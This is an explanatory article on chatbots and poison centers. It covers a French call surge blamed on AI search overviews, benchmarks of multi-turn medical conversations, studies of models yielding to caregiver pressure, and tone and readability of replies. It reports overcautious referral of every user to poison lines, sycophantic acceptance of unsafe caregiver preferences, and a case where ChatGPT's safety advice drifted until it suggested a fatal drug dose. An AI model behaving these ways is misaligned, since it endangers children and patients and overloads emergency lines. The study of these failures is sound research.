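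On October 14, the association of French poison centers asked the health ministry for an extra 2 million euros a year, about 250,000 per center if split equally. The ministry told AFP it was studying solutions. Von Fabeck wrote to Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Anthropic to ask for better answers, and the Toulouse center asked AI companies to stop referring people to it by default. AFP reported no reply to von Fabeck by November 26, and Cybernews reported no reply to the Toulouse center.

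### Did AI Overviews cause the surge?

The AI's launch probably caused much of the rise in calls, though nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison. Calls rose in several cities soon after the launch, and callers mentioned the AI. Simon also says Marseille has seen no more poisonings than before, which suggests people are calling about things they would once have ignored. The launch explains the timing better than chatbots in general do, because people in France had been using ChatGPT for years by then.

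The size of the increase also roughly fits. If calls double and every extra caller was referred by an AI, half of all callers will mention one, which is about what Langrand reports. Marseille's 78 percent increase covers July and August, but only 40 of those 62 days came on or after the July 23 launch. If calls were otherwise steady and the whole increase came after the launch, calls rose by about 121 percent over those 40 days, and the later figure of 140 percent would be only a modest further rise.

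But AFP doesn't say which period the centers used for comparison. If it was the spring, the summer may account for some of the increase, since Iceland's poison center always sees a peak in July, according to Vísir's *„Vitum ekki hundrað prósent hvað er í þessu*. Ordinary growth is too slow to explain the rest. The Swiss poison line handled 4.6 percent more consultations in 2025 than in 2024, after annual growth of 2 to 4 percent in earlier years, according to Keystone-ATS's *Intoxications*. Even the increase in Toulouse is nearly five times as large as the Swiss increase in 2025.

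Langrand's "half of callers" is hard to interpret without knowing what callers did before July. Many people look things up before they call, and some of those who now mention Google would have called anyway. A caller who has "consulted Google" may have read an ordinary web page below the overview. If half of callers already said this in June, the figure wouldn't be evidence of a change. That seems unlikely, given how struck the staff are by it, but a tally from before the launch would show whether the share has risen.

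Mushroom poisonings make the autumn call figures harder to interpret. The region around Bordeaux recorded 211 in October 2026, compared with 74 in October 2025. Magali Labadie, who heads the Bordeaux center, connects the increase to people who identify their harvest with AI or an app. She may be partly right, because even the best of 12 identification tools in a test cited by SeniorActu was wrong nearly 15 percent of the time. A good year for mushrooms could have the same effect. Either way, these are real poisonings that a poison center would want to hear about. They can't explain the increase in calls in July and August, when few people pick mushrooms.

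In the United States, by contrast, Arizona center director Steve Dudley says in KGUN 9's *You name it, we've seen it* that the public's calls for information have fallen in recent years as people turned to search engines and AI. So these tools can replace calls as well as generate them. Which effect is larger presumably depends on what the answers say. AFP's report doesn't quote any of the French overviews, so it isn't known whether they told everyone to call or only people with certain symptoms.

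Researchers could find out by entering the callers' questions into Google from a French address and scoring the overviews on the five parts of a referral. To estimate the effect on calls, they would need several years of daily counts from all eight centers and from a country where nothing changed in July 2026.

### "Call us first" and "stop sending everyone"

Many poison centers have long told the public to call about anything doubtful. The California Poison Control System wants people to call it first with any question that begins "My child ate…" or "Is this toxic?", and its list in the Oakdale Leader of reasons to call includes swallowed toothpaste. UVA Health's *Why Poison Centers* says that calling its center in Virginia is faster and safer than relying on AI. French advice in Pourquoi Docteur is to call after any exposure to a potentially toxic product, without waiting for symptoms.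 A chatbot that sends everyone to a poison center gives advice close to what the centers themselves have published.

There is a strong case for calling a poison center first, because some dangerous exposures cause no early symptoms and a specialist can usually spare the family a trip to hospital. The RAND study estimates that American centers save $3.1 billion a year in medical costs and lost productivity, or $16.77 for every dollar spent on them, according to HealthDay's *Poison Control Centers Save America Billions Of Dollars Every Year, Report Finds* (2026). Their funding nevertheless fell by 8 percent between 2011 and 2024, and public demand has also fallen, which gives centers good reason to welcome callers.

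This helps explain the warm reception of the New Jersey case described earlier, in which an AI platform sent a pregnant woman to the Poison Help line. Diane Calello, the center's medical director, told Rutgers Health that the most interesting part was the platform's recognition that it couldn't give the woman a personal assessment. The platform gave the right service and phone number for the country. But a chatbot that refers everyone would have given the same reply, so the case can't show that the platform recognized this limit.

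Helena Líndal, who heads Iceland's poison center, is also glad that AI now sends people to her service, but she warns against following its advice blindly. A colleague in Estonia asked ChatGPT about the same poisoning in Estonian and Russian and received completely different instructions. Líndal's center took 3,800 calls last year, about ten a day, so it can probably handle a few more. The Paris center handles about 110 cases on an ordinary day, and its calls sometimes double.

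The French centers object to chatbots giving their number by default, whether or not there is a plausible danger. They don't dispute that people with a real exposure should call. Their earlier advice had little need to cover expired yogurt, perhaps because few people would look up a number and call a toxicologist about it. An overview that displays the number next to an alarming sentence saves people from having to look it up.

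Thomas Lefèvre, a doctor and AI researcher interviewed by AFP, thinks AI companies refuse any responsibility for health and will always refer users to poison centers so that nobody can accuse them of failing a patient. He also says the companies fall under neither French nor European law, which is wrong for at least one recipient of von Fabeck's letter, the French company Mistral AI. His explanation for the referrals is plausible, but he offers no evidence of the companies' motives, and a company concerned only with liability would be unlikely to hide its health disclaimer behind a button. The caution could also come from official advice in the models' training data or from tests that reward any referral.

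Whatever the motive for a referral, different people bear the consequences of a needless call and a missed poisoning. Suppose, for illustration, that catching a poisoning the parent would have missed is worth $100,000. At the American average of $85 per exposure case, a call is worth making if the chance of catching one exceeds 85 ÷ 100,000, or about 1 in 1,200. By that standard a chatbot should refer people freely, though not for something as harmless as eating yogurt. But this calculation only holds when somebody is free to answer. When the line is full, a needless call can also delay a doctor whose patient needs an antidote, so the threshold should be higher. The developer bears neither the expense of the call nor the harm from the delay, but a missed poisoning could bring it a lawsuit and bad publicity.

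The French centers are considering several remedies besides more money. A recorded message could ask callers without symptoms to ring back during office hours, which would free the line in the evening but could turn away someone who has taken a large dose of acetaminophen and still feels well. Publishing more plain answers about harmless exposures might be safer, since chatbots could repeat those instead of giving a telephone number. The Belgian center has already changed its website, but von Fabeck says it is too early to tell whether that has worked.

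## Follow-up questions and conversations of several turns

A parent who writes "my daughter got into the ibuprofen, is that bad?" hasn't given enough information to work out the dose, so a good reply has to include a question. A test that scores only the first reply can show at most whether the chatbot asks one. It can't show how the chatbot uses the answer, whether it changes its advice when the parent corrects the strength or reports a new symptom, or whether anyone checks on the child later.

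None of the ten toxicology tests in the earlier table appears to have scored a conversation in which the chatbot had to find out a missing fact. The reworded questions in the Spanish test came closest, but the researchers supplied the extra information without the chatbot asking for it. HealthBench includes conversations of several turns, but the earlier replies are already written and only the last one is scored. There seems to be no such test for poisonings, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of illness.

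Some researchers acknowledge the limits of single-turn testing. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* notes that it did not test whether chatbots ask follow-up questions or revise their assessments. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for triage chatbots that patients use directly, argues that a single snapshot can't show whether a system updates its advice as the patient discloses more.

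### One bottle, four messages

Suppose the parent in the ibuprofen example sends four messages, and the study's reference answer is that a child can stay at home if the dose is below 100 mg/kg. As before, the figures only illustrate scoring.

The first message gives no amount, strength or body weight. A good reply is short. It tells the parent to call an ambulance if the girl is hard to wake, has trouble breathing or has a seizure. It also gives the poison center's number and asks what the label says and how much is missing. *CARE-Bench* similarly suggests that the best response to a vague question may be a few targeted questions with brief safety precautions, rather than a long answer that mixes home care, warnings and questions.

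In the second message, the parent writes that the label says 40 mg/mL and the 30 mL bottle is empty. The girl could have swallowed 30 × 40 = 1,200 mg. If the chatbot had assumed a 20 mg/mL liquid, it should now double its estimate and say so plainly, because the parent may already have acted on the lower figure. For 1,200 mg, the advice depends on whether the girl weighs more or less than 12 kg, so the chatbot should ask her weight next.

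The parent replies that the child weighs 13 kg, so the dose is at most 92 mg/kg, even if she drank the whole bottle. The reference answer is therefore to stay at home. A good reply also lists the symptoms that would change this advice and gives a time to check on her. webPOISONCONTROL follows up automatically, but a chatbot usually has to leave the checking to the parent.

In the fourth message, the parent says that the child has become very sleepy. The reply should first tell the parent to try to wake her, to call an ambulance if she doesn't wake easily or is breathing strangely, and otherwise to take her to an emergency department now. Only then should it ask what other medicines were within reach, since she may have taken something else. The chatbot can't look at her, so it can't tell whether this may just be her nap time. If it repeated the 92 mg/kg figure and told the parent not to worry,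 its arithmetic would be right, but the child could still die.

A workable rule is for the chatbot to ask a question first only if the answer could change what the parent should do in the next few minutes. If a child has drain cleaner in the eye, no answer would change the advice to start rinsing. The triage rubric in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) checks whether an assistant asked appropriate clarifying questions "before making suggestions". This suits most of medicine, but it could penalize a chatbot for correctly advising the parent to rinse the eye before asking anything. A poisoning rubric would have to specify for each message whether advice or a question should come first.

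### Do chatbots ask?

Chatbots seem to ask the right questions when told to conduct an interview. *ELICITED* (2026) had language models act as triage clinicians and found that most asked early about a similar set of high-priority matters. It is less clear whether they ask when a user simply types a question. According to *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), physicians who recently reviewed public chatbots' answers to patients repeatedly found missing information and a failure to take an appropriate history.

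Chatbots may also ask the wrong questions. In *ELICITED*, several strong general-purpose models asked a larger share of their questions about symptom details. This makes sense for chest pain, but when a toddler has just emptied a bottle, it is more useful to ask about the bottle.

A follow-up question, even a good one, helps only if the user replies. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment with real patients, analyzed 1,192 messages from 956 medical visits in which the patient had access to a chatbot. If every visit produced at least one message, at most 236 visits (about a quarter) produced a second. Those patients were already seeing a doctor, so they had less reason to continue than a parent alone at night. Still, the first reply should be safe for someone who never writes back.

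### When people use the chatbot

The best evidence on real users comes from a randomized trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford published in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they liked.

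When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent. Neither result was better than the control group's.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined, the user's first message contained only part of the important information. The models often mentioned a relevant condition, but many users did not include it in their final answer. A parent could similarly overlook advice to go to the hospital if a reply lists it third among four possibilities.

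The participants read about an imaginary illness, so they had no child to observe and no reason to be afraid. A real parent might notice more symptoms but describe them less clearly. The three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with current ones, so the size of the gap today is unknown. Better models could narrow it by asking for details the user left out. More medical knowledge alone would not help much, because the models already got 94.9 percent of the diagnoses right.

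### Facts that arrive in pieces

Even if the chatbot asks a follow-up question and the parent answers, it still has to combine facts from several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that models are bad at this. The researchers split 600 complete instructions into fragments and had a simulated user reveal at most one fragment per turn. The tasks included writing code and solving school mathematics problems, but none were medical. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39 percent compared with giving the whole instruction at once.

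The models kept 95.1 percent of their original performance when all the fragments were in one message, so rewording was not the main cause. In conversation, the models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Two turns were enough to produce the effect.

Laban and colleagues attribute the losses partly to models that answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then stick to their first answer. In the ibuprofen conversation, such a model would assume the weaker liquid and never fully drop that assumption. They also found that models rely too heavily on the first and last turns, and in this conversation the strength and the weight come in the two middle messages.

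Restating the facts helped a little. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it had the full instruction from the start and 59.1 when the facts arrived one at a time. It scored 65.3 when each message repeated everything so far, and 76.6 when a final message summed up the facts. A parent who has collected all the facts might therefore get a better answer by putting them in one message in a new chat, although nobody has tested this on poisonings.

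The newest models in this experiment, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were from early 2025. The 2026 medical studies mostly test whether models give in to a user's wishes, so they can't show whether current models still lose track of scattered facts.

### Giving way to the user

A chatbot should change its advice when a child becomes drowsy, but not because the parent would rather stay at home. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give in to this kind of pressure. A simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns while the symptoms stayed the same, so any change in the model's diagnosis was a response to the conversation rather than to new evidence.

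When a patient suggested a wrong diagnosis close to the right one, nine models adopted it in 32.1 percent of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7 percent, so these newer models resist better. But they often switched to some other diagnosis, and counting those changes raises the figures to 29.5 and 41.5 percent. Across the nine models, the leading diagnosis changed in 65 percent of conversations when the patient expressed doubt without naming an illness. However, the study excluded patients under 12, and a parent usually argues about what to do rather than about the diagnosis.

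Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to a parent's in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*. They wrote 450 cases in which a caregiver seeks advice for someone else, a third of them about children. For each case, they defined an appropriate action and a worse one, such as giving unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine to a baby who spits up. A simulated caregiver then either asked neutral follow-up questions or kept requesting the worse action, for up to five turns. The last two columns of the table below count only cases in which the model's first answer to a neutral question was appropriate.

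| Model | Appropriate first answer | Inappropriate by turn five, neutral follow-up | Inappropriate by turn five, caregiver wants the worse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% |

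Every model's rate rose most right after the caregiver's first follow-up, when Claude Sonnet 5's went from 7.1 to 42 percent. Practical objections were especially effective, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 33.9 to 65.2 percent. One such objection, which might well be true, is that the hospital is an hour away and the parent's two other children are asleep. In pediatric cases where the caregiver had both a persona, such as the practical one, and a preference for the worse action, an instruction to put the patient's care first lowered Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 56.7 to 42.1 percent.

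These rates are probably too high, because a language model judged the answers. When two medical trainees reviewed a sample, the caregiver's preference raised the failure rate by 20 points in one trainee's ratings and 16.7 in the other's, compared with 46.7 in the language model's. Even the smaller increases would be worrying.

*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) ran 600 scripted dialogues on 20 models, including some on a topic familiar to poison centers, taking two products that both contain acetaminophen. Unsafe agreement rose from 5.9 percent of replies to the first message to 75.7 percent of replies to the fifth, which demanded that the model agree. In one of the acetaminophen dialogues, GPT-OSS-120B gave safe answers for three turns and then gave in, despite an instruction not to be sycophantic (too ready to agree with the user). Among the newer models, GPT-5.4-Mini agreed to something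 unsafe at least once in 50.3 percent of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 94.7 percent.

The script is harsh, and a reply that supports the user's belief at all counts as unsafe, even if its warnings are sound. The rate fell from 58.5 to 39 percent between the second and third messages, when the user switched from citing personal experience to citing what friends and family thought, so the wording of each message matters as well as the length of the conversation.

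Models give in much less often in gentler tests. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models, challenging them with one false claim per trial. The models gave in 6.99 percent of the time when the claim followed a correct answer and 2.53 percent when it was in the first message. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions cut the rate from 3.73 to 1.34 percent for first messages, but only from 7.80 to 6.30 percent after a correct answer. Giving a chatbot a poison center's protocols may also help less once a parent starts to argue. The rates varied more between questions than between models, so a poisoning test would need to cover many different substances.

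Current models still give way when a simulated user pushes back, at rates from under 7 to over 70 percent depending on the model and how hard the user pushes. These rates vary too much to predict how often models would give way to a real parent.

### The claim that chatbots drift

In Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns*, Craig Smollin says that chatbots often begin with good advice but can eventually give unsafe answers about drugs, for instance when users ask the same question in different ways. The article cites one press report as an example.

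That report, SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), is about the 19-year-old mentioned earlier who died after taking kratom and Xanax. The journalists reviewed 18 months of his chat logs, which his mother supplied. ChatGPT refused to discuss drug use with him in November 2023 but later helped him plan it. In one exchange, he asked about combining a "high dose" of Xanax with cannabis, and ChatGPT warned him. When he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it gave him specific advice.

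Two weeks before his death, someone typing on his account reported an enormous Xanax overdose. ChatGPT correctly called it a life-threatening emergency, but its answers became more accommodating over the next ten hours. When the user asked about blurred vision and said they didn't want to hear about the dangers because they didn't want to worry, ChatGPT answered that it was probably a temporary side effect. Smollin told SFGATE that he couldn't have answered that question without discussing the dangers.

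The logs also complicate Drummond's short account of the final conversation. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and said to take Xanax only if he had not had alcohol or other depressants, but it still suggested a dose. He had been drinking. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to the summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Advice Allegedly Leads to Fatal Overdose* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT advised him to combine all three substances, including alcohol. The excerpts SFGATE published don't show that, but the complaint may rely on other messages.

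The case shows that drift can happen, and OpenAI has written that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. But it doesn't show that drift happens often. SFGATE reported on this young man because he died. He had pressed the chatbot for answers over many months, and ChatGPT was drawing on a long history of his earlier chats. A parent who finds an empty bottle has no such history and wants the child to be safe.

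The benchmarks support the claim better than the press case does. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models' responses to users who had said they would treat themselves. Its follow-up messages changed only the framing of the request, much as Smollin describes, and models that had answered safely at first still gave unsafe help later. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, some advice got worse even after neutral follow-up, in 19.3 percent of cases for Claude Sonnet 5 and 3.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. So the warning is fair for some models but exaggerated for others. The deterioration can begin with the second message, so it may affect even a short conversation about a toddler.

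### Simulated callers

Nearly all of these studies simulated the user with a language model or a script, mainly because this is cheap. Laban and colleagues estimate that their simulations cost about $5,000, or roughly 2.5 cents per conversation. At that rate, a poison center could test a chatbot on every common household product, with a dozen different simulated callers for each.

Simulated users provide information too readily. Bean and colleagues' simulated participants identified a relevant condition about 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than their human participants did. Laban and colleagues think they underestimated the problem, partly because their simulated user always supplied enough facts by the end of the conversation. Manoranjan and colleagues concede that their simulated patients used clinical terms that a layperson probably wouldn't know.

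A panicked parent might answer a different question from the one the chatbot asked, or stop typing because the child has started to vomit. Bruce Ruck of the New Jersey center told Rutgers Health that the most important information is sometimes "what emerges during a conversation". A simulated caller who gives the product's strength and the child's weight in the first message removes the need for that conversation.

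Researchers can build some of this difficulty into simulated users. *SIM-UT* (2026) uses simulated users to test three health chatbots. One of these is a chatbot in Kenya that deals with diabetes and pregnancy, and the test checks that it still gives urgent advice when the user plays down the symptoms. In a poisoning test, the simulated caller could give the patient's weight only if asked, correct the product's strength halfway through, and describe drowsiness as "probably just tired".

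But simulated callers can also be too stubborn. In the pressure tests, they keep asking for the worse option whatever the chatbot says, while many parents would accept a clear explanation the first time. Simulated callers can therefore make a chatbot seem better at gathering facts, and worse at sticking to its advice, than it would be with real callers. Recorded poison center calls could help correct both errors, because they show which facts callers volunteer, which ones the specialist has to ask for, and how often callers argue with the advice.

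## Tone toward a frightened caregiver

A frightened parent still has to read a label correctly, understand instructions and follow them. The wording of a reply can make these tasks easier or harder, even when the medical content is the same.

*Poisons and panic!*, a 1997 study, used four-point scales to rate how panicked the caller sounded and how toxic the substance was in 100 recorded calls to the National Capital Poison Center about children under ten. The two scores matched in only 36 percent of calls. In 57 percent the caller was more panicked than the substance warranted, and in 7 percent the caller was too calm. The child needed medical treatment in only one of the 57 calls where the caller was too panicked, compared with three of the seven where the caller was too calm.

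That contrast comes partly from the method, because a caller can count as too calm only if the substance is fairly toxic. The sample is also small and nearly thirty years old. Still, the finding suggests that a soothing tone suits most callers and is dangerous for a few. A specialist can at least hear the caller's voice, whereas a typed "is this bad??" could come from a parent who is too worried or one who is too calm.

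### How specialists talk to callers

The Star's *From medicine to mercury, this control centre handles various poisoning cases* (2024) quotes a call to the California Poison Control System from a mother whose toddler had drunk some stain remover. The girl was acting normally but had her "disgusted face" on. The operator explained that most stain removers are detergent-based and cause only mild effects, such as an upset stomach. This explanation gives the mother a reason to feel reassured and tells her what to expect, so she is less likely to panic if the child feels sick later.

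In Stars and Stripes' *The fascinating, crucial work of a poison control center* (2024), a mother says her child has just eaten a tube of toothpaste. The operator replies that a small amount of fluoride won't hurt the girl and suggests giving her milk. The reply sounds calm, but whether that calm is justified depends on how much toothpaste was in the tube. A full 100 g tube at 1,000 parts per million contains 100 mg of fluoride, which is not a small amount for a toddler. The operator may well have asked about the amount in a part of the call that the newspaper left out, but someone scoring only the printed reply couldn't tell.

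Lee Ellington, Sally Planalp, Barbara Crouch and their colleagues have studied poison center calls more systematically. They adapted the Roter Interaction Analysis System, which sorts the remarks in a medical conversation into categories such as questions, information and emotional talk. In a preliminary study, they selected calls from people who had followed the advice and people who hadn't, then coded the recordings. Staff directed most of the conversation. Adherence was lower for older patients and was associated with the share of staff remarks that expressed partnership with the caller ("let's work out what she took" would be an example). Whether positive or negative, this association wouldn't show that such remarks change what callers do, since a specialist may talk differently to someone who already sounds reluctant.

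The group later coded a year's sample of calls about exposures that specialists had judged moderate or major, and found four styles. Some calls were mainly clinical information, and others were mainly the specialist's questions and the caller's answers. In the third style, the specialist spent more time building a relationship with the caller, and in the fourth, both expressed a lot of emotion. The style was related to the kind of call and to which specialist answered.

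According to the grant summary on Grantome, the researchers also planned to use 1,000 coded calls in a larger test of whether communication affects outcomes. The titles of the ten publications listed there don't clearly indicate such a result, though one of the papers may contain it.

Much of the other evidence comes from what specialists think works. Ellington, Sheldon and colleagues (2008), in *An Examination of Adherence Strategies and Challenges in Poison Control Communication*, asked six nurses and four pharmacists how they judge whether a caller will follow advice to go to hospital. Rothwell, Ellington and colleagues (2011), in *Tele-health*, collected telephone strategies from 25 specialists in three focus groups. The 537 people in another survey, most of them specialists, rated communication skills as extremely important but said their training had put little emphasis on these skills.

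Koh, Wise and colleagues (2025), in *Tele-triaging*, interviewed 12 specialists in New South Wales, mainly about calls concerning older adults. The specialists considered the caller's anxiety and command of English when deciding how far to rely on what the caller said. They repeated the sequence of events back to the caller, and later judged whether the caller had taken in the advice. If they had doubts, they often sent the patient to hospital. A caller's fear can therefore affect whether the patient is sent to hospital, as well as how the advice is worded. A chatbot could partly check a parent's understanding by asking them to type back what they are going to do next.

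Better communication may not change behavior much. *Examining the relationship between healthcare practitioners' communication and patient adherence to treatment*, a systematic review, pooled four trials in which pharmacists tried to improve adherence through communication. The effect was 0.13 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.08 to 0.33, so it may be zero. But those trials concerned taking medication as prescribed, which is a different problem from getting a parent to leave for the hospital immediately.

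### Features that raters can score

"Tone" is too vague to score as a whole. Two raters could agree that a reply has a poor tone, one because they dislike its length and the other because they find it alarming. The table therefore divides tone into seven features.

| Feature | What a rater could check |
|---|---|
| Action first | Whether the first sentence tells the parent what to do |
| Length | How many words come before the last essential instruction |
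| Reading level | The school grade needed to read the reply, and any unexplained medical terms |
| Calm wording | Capitals, exclamation marks and dramatic words that don't affect the advice |
| Acknowledgment of fear | Whether the reply recognizes the parent's fear briefly, without delaying the action |
| Alarm out of proportion | Whether the wording implies more danger than the reference answer does |
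| Reassurance without grounds | Whether the reply calls the child safe before the necessary facts are known |

Someone who knows no toxicology could score most of the first five. The last two require a reference answer, because a scorer has to know the risk to judge whether a warning is excessive.

If a child has licked some dish soap, a chatbot could write that detergents can cause aspiration and respiratory distress, or that the child may spit up and will most likely be fine. Both statements are true, but the first omits how rare such complications are. Answers like the first could explain why some French callers told poison centers that an AI had frightened them. For a swallowed button battery, however, "this is an emergency, go to hospital now" is proportionate, and a chatbot can say it without capitals or a list of horrible complications.

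Reassurance can be unfounded even when it turns out to be right. In the acetaminophen example, "she'll be fine" would be a guess if the chatbot said it before the parent had given the child's weight. General reassurance has the same weakness. HRSA's *Calling Poison Help*, a US government page, tells callers to stay calm because not all medicines and household products are poisonous. That is sensible advice before a call, but it gives no information about the particular product involved.

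The Maryland Poison Center's *Why So Many Questions?* acknowledges that some callers get frustrated when they want a quick answer and get a series of questions instead. A chatbot could reduce this frustration by briefly explaining why it is asking, as in "How much does she weigh? The dangerous dose depends on it."

### Empathy and reading level in chatbot studies

The best-known study of chatbot empathy is the 2023 comparison by John Ayers and colleagues, mentioned earlier. Health professionals rated ChatGPT's and physicians' replies to 195 questions from a Reddit forum, without checking the replies for accuracy. They judged 45.1 percent of ChatGPT's replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of the physicians'. But ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, and the physicians were volunteers answering strangers online.

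Chatbots don't always score higher than physicians on empathy. *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* used Chinese-language questions from autistic patients and reported average empathy scores of 3.64 for ChatGPT, 3.13 for physicians and 3.11 for Baidu's ERNIE Bot.

In 2024, Hunter and colleagues wrote eight questions a parent might ask about each of three imaginary children in intensive care and told GPT-4 to answer at a sixth-grade reading level, according to Healio's *ChatGPT may help physicians answer questions from parents* (2024). Six intensive care physicians rated the 24 answers. Physician's Weekly reports that the median empathy score was 5 out of 6 and the reading level was grade 8.7. GPT-4 had full patient profiles, which a chatbot answering a worried parent at home lacks.

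Shi and colleagues asked the chatbots for plain language in their vitamin D test of May 2026, but even the easiest answers to read, from ChatGPT-5.5, averaged grade 9.8 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula. Answers from ByteDance's Doubao averaged 14.3, which is college level. Doubao also tied with DeepSeek for the highest median empathy score, 5 out of 5. ChatGPT scored 4.5, Gemini 4.2 and Qianwen 4.

In *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia*, Pu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 33 parents' questions to five chatbots, including ChatGPT-5, on December 14, 2025. All five exceeded the recommended sixth-grade reading level, although more than 90 percent of their answers were clinically accurate. The study did not score empathy. *Paging Dr. ChatGPT* reported a similar reading level for answers about ear, nose and throat emergencies, with an average of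 14.1, about seven years above the level recommended in Australia.

No poisoning study appears to have scored a chatbot's tone toward a caregiver. Yong and colleagues write that ChatGPT's toxicology answers received high ratings for readability. The closest result is the experts' rating of the text in the Spanish comparison with four toxicologists, but a toxicologist's opinion of the writing is weak evidence of how it would affect a frightened parent.

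### How good are the measures?

The Flesch-Kincaid grade depends only on the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59.

"Take her to the emergency department immediately" has seven words and 16 syllables, which gives it a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 14.1. "Take her to the ER now" scores 0.5. "She is fine. Let her sleep" would be terrible advice for the drowsy child in the ibuprofen example, but it scores −2.6, the easiest of the three. The formula is meant for longer passages, so single sentences exaggerate the problem. But even in a long reply, it counts "emergency" as a difficult word, though nearly every parent knows it, and it doesn't account for the order of the instructions.

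Difficult language may still have practical consequences. In *Telephone triage utilization among patients with limited English proficiency*, 60.9 percent of callers who used an interpreter followed the nurse's advice, compared with 69.4 percent of other callers. The gap was especially large for advice to call an ambulance or visit an emergency department. Some callers who used an interpreter may have understood the advice but worried about the bill, so the figures can't show how much of the gap comes from language.

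Preparing chatbot answers for evaluation can also remove formatting that matters in an emergency. Pu and colleagues deleted emojis and distinctive formatting to hide which chatbot had written each answer, and turned bullet points into sentences before calculating the reading level. Both steps are reasonable for their purpose, but a parent would see the original layout, which might put "Call 911" in bold at the top or leave it in the fourth bullet point.

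Empathy ratings have a different weakness because the raters are calm. Shi and colleagues used five health professionals, who agreed well with one another (an intraclass correlation of 0.876, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that they had a common idea of empathy, but a parent in a crisis may not share it. A sentence about how worrying this must be can seem kind to a calm rater but maddening to someone whose child is coughing.

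Empathy scores on one subject may not hold for another either. Kendall's W, used here to measure how consistently some chatbots outscore others across the questions, was only 0.071 for empathy in the vitamin D study but 0.594 in *Public-facing health information on achalasia generated by large language models*, a study of a swallowing disorder. The studies tested partly different chatbots, which may also contribute to the difference.

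Length may explain some of the warmth in the Ayers comparison, but longer replies aren't always warmer. In *Assessing the Accuracy of ChatGPT in Answering Questions About Prolonged Disorders of Consciousness*, raters found GPT-4o more empathetic than o1, although its answers were shorter, averaging about 320 words to o1's roughly 450. A brief reply to a frightened parent could therefore still be kind.

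Researchers could test wording more directly by showing volunteers a reply for 20 seconds while a recording of a crying child plays, then asking what they would do first. If two replies give the same advice but more people get the first step right after reading one of them, that reply is better for an emergency, even if it scores lower on empathy. Recruiting parents shouldn't be too hard, since 191 caregivers rated GPT-4o's answers to pediatric questions in one online survey.

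### Should tone count in an emergency?

The best argument for scoring tone separately from correctness is that readers can easily mistake one for the other. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, physicians flagged 16 of 100 ChatGPT answers as potentially harmful. Only one of the 16 was flagged by more than one physician, so some may have been harmless. Patients rated the 16 answers no lower for empathy or usefulness than the rest, while physicians rated them significantly less useful and less correct.

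In the vitamin D study, Doubao tied for the highest empathy score but had the lowest share of safe answers, 38 of 44, compared with 42 for ChatGPT. That difference in safety could easily be chance, but a combined score would hide even a real difference. If a test averaged accuracy and empathy, a reply scoring 3 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 for empathy would tie with one scoring 4 on both.

The case for ignoring tone is that a child who has stopped breathing needs an ambulance, and a cold reply that opens with this is better than a warm one that takes two sentences to reach it. There is little evidence that empathy makes callers follow advice. Rewarding warmth could also encourage developers to build chatbots that tell parents what they want to hear, when current models already back down too often under pressure.

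These are good reasons to leave the empathy score out of emergency cases, but they don't apply to the order of the instructions, the reading level or false reassurance, which can all affect whether the child gets help in time. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, information quality, and readability of publicly accessible LLM-based chatbots*, a study of head injuries, identified 27 potentially harmful answers, with problems that included overly reassuring statements about brain scans and too little caution with children. A test that ignored wording might miss some of these problems.

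Evaluators could sensibly score correctness first and use tone only to rank replies that recommend the right level of care. Acknowledging fear could then earn credit in the dish soap case, where the parent has time to read it and may need little else. In the battery case, it should earn no credit if it comes before the instruction to go to hospital.

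## When the caregiver says it was their fault

Parents who ask about a poisoning often explain how it happened, and some blame themselves. Disclosed culpability is a user's statement that they caused the exposure by mistake, neglect or a deliberate act. It could change a chatbot's reply even when the child needs the same care. Fear of having to admit this could also keep a parent from asking at all.

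### Four versions of one ingestion

Suppose a 12 kg two-year-old boy has swallowed 10 mL of children's diphenhydramine, an allergy medicine that causes drowsiness, at 2.5 mg/mL. His dose is 25 mg, or 2.1 mg/kg. Suppose also that the study's reference answer is home care for doses below 7.5 mg/kg. As before, the figures only illustrate scoring.

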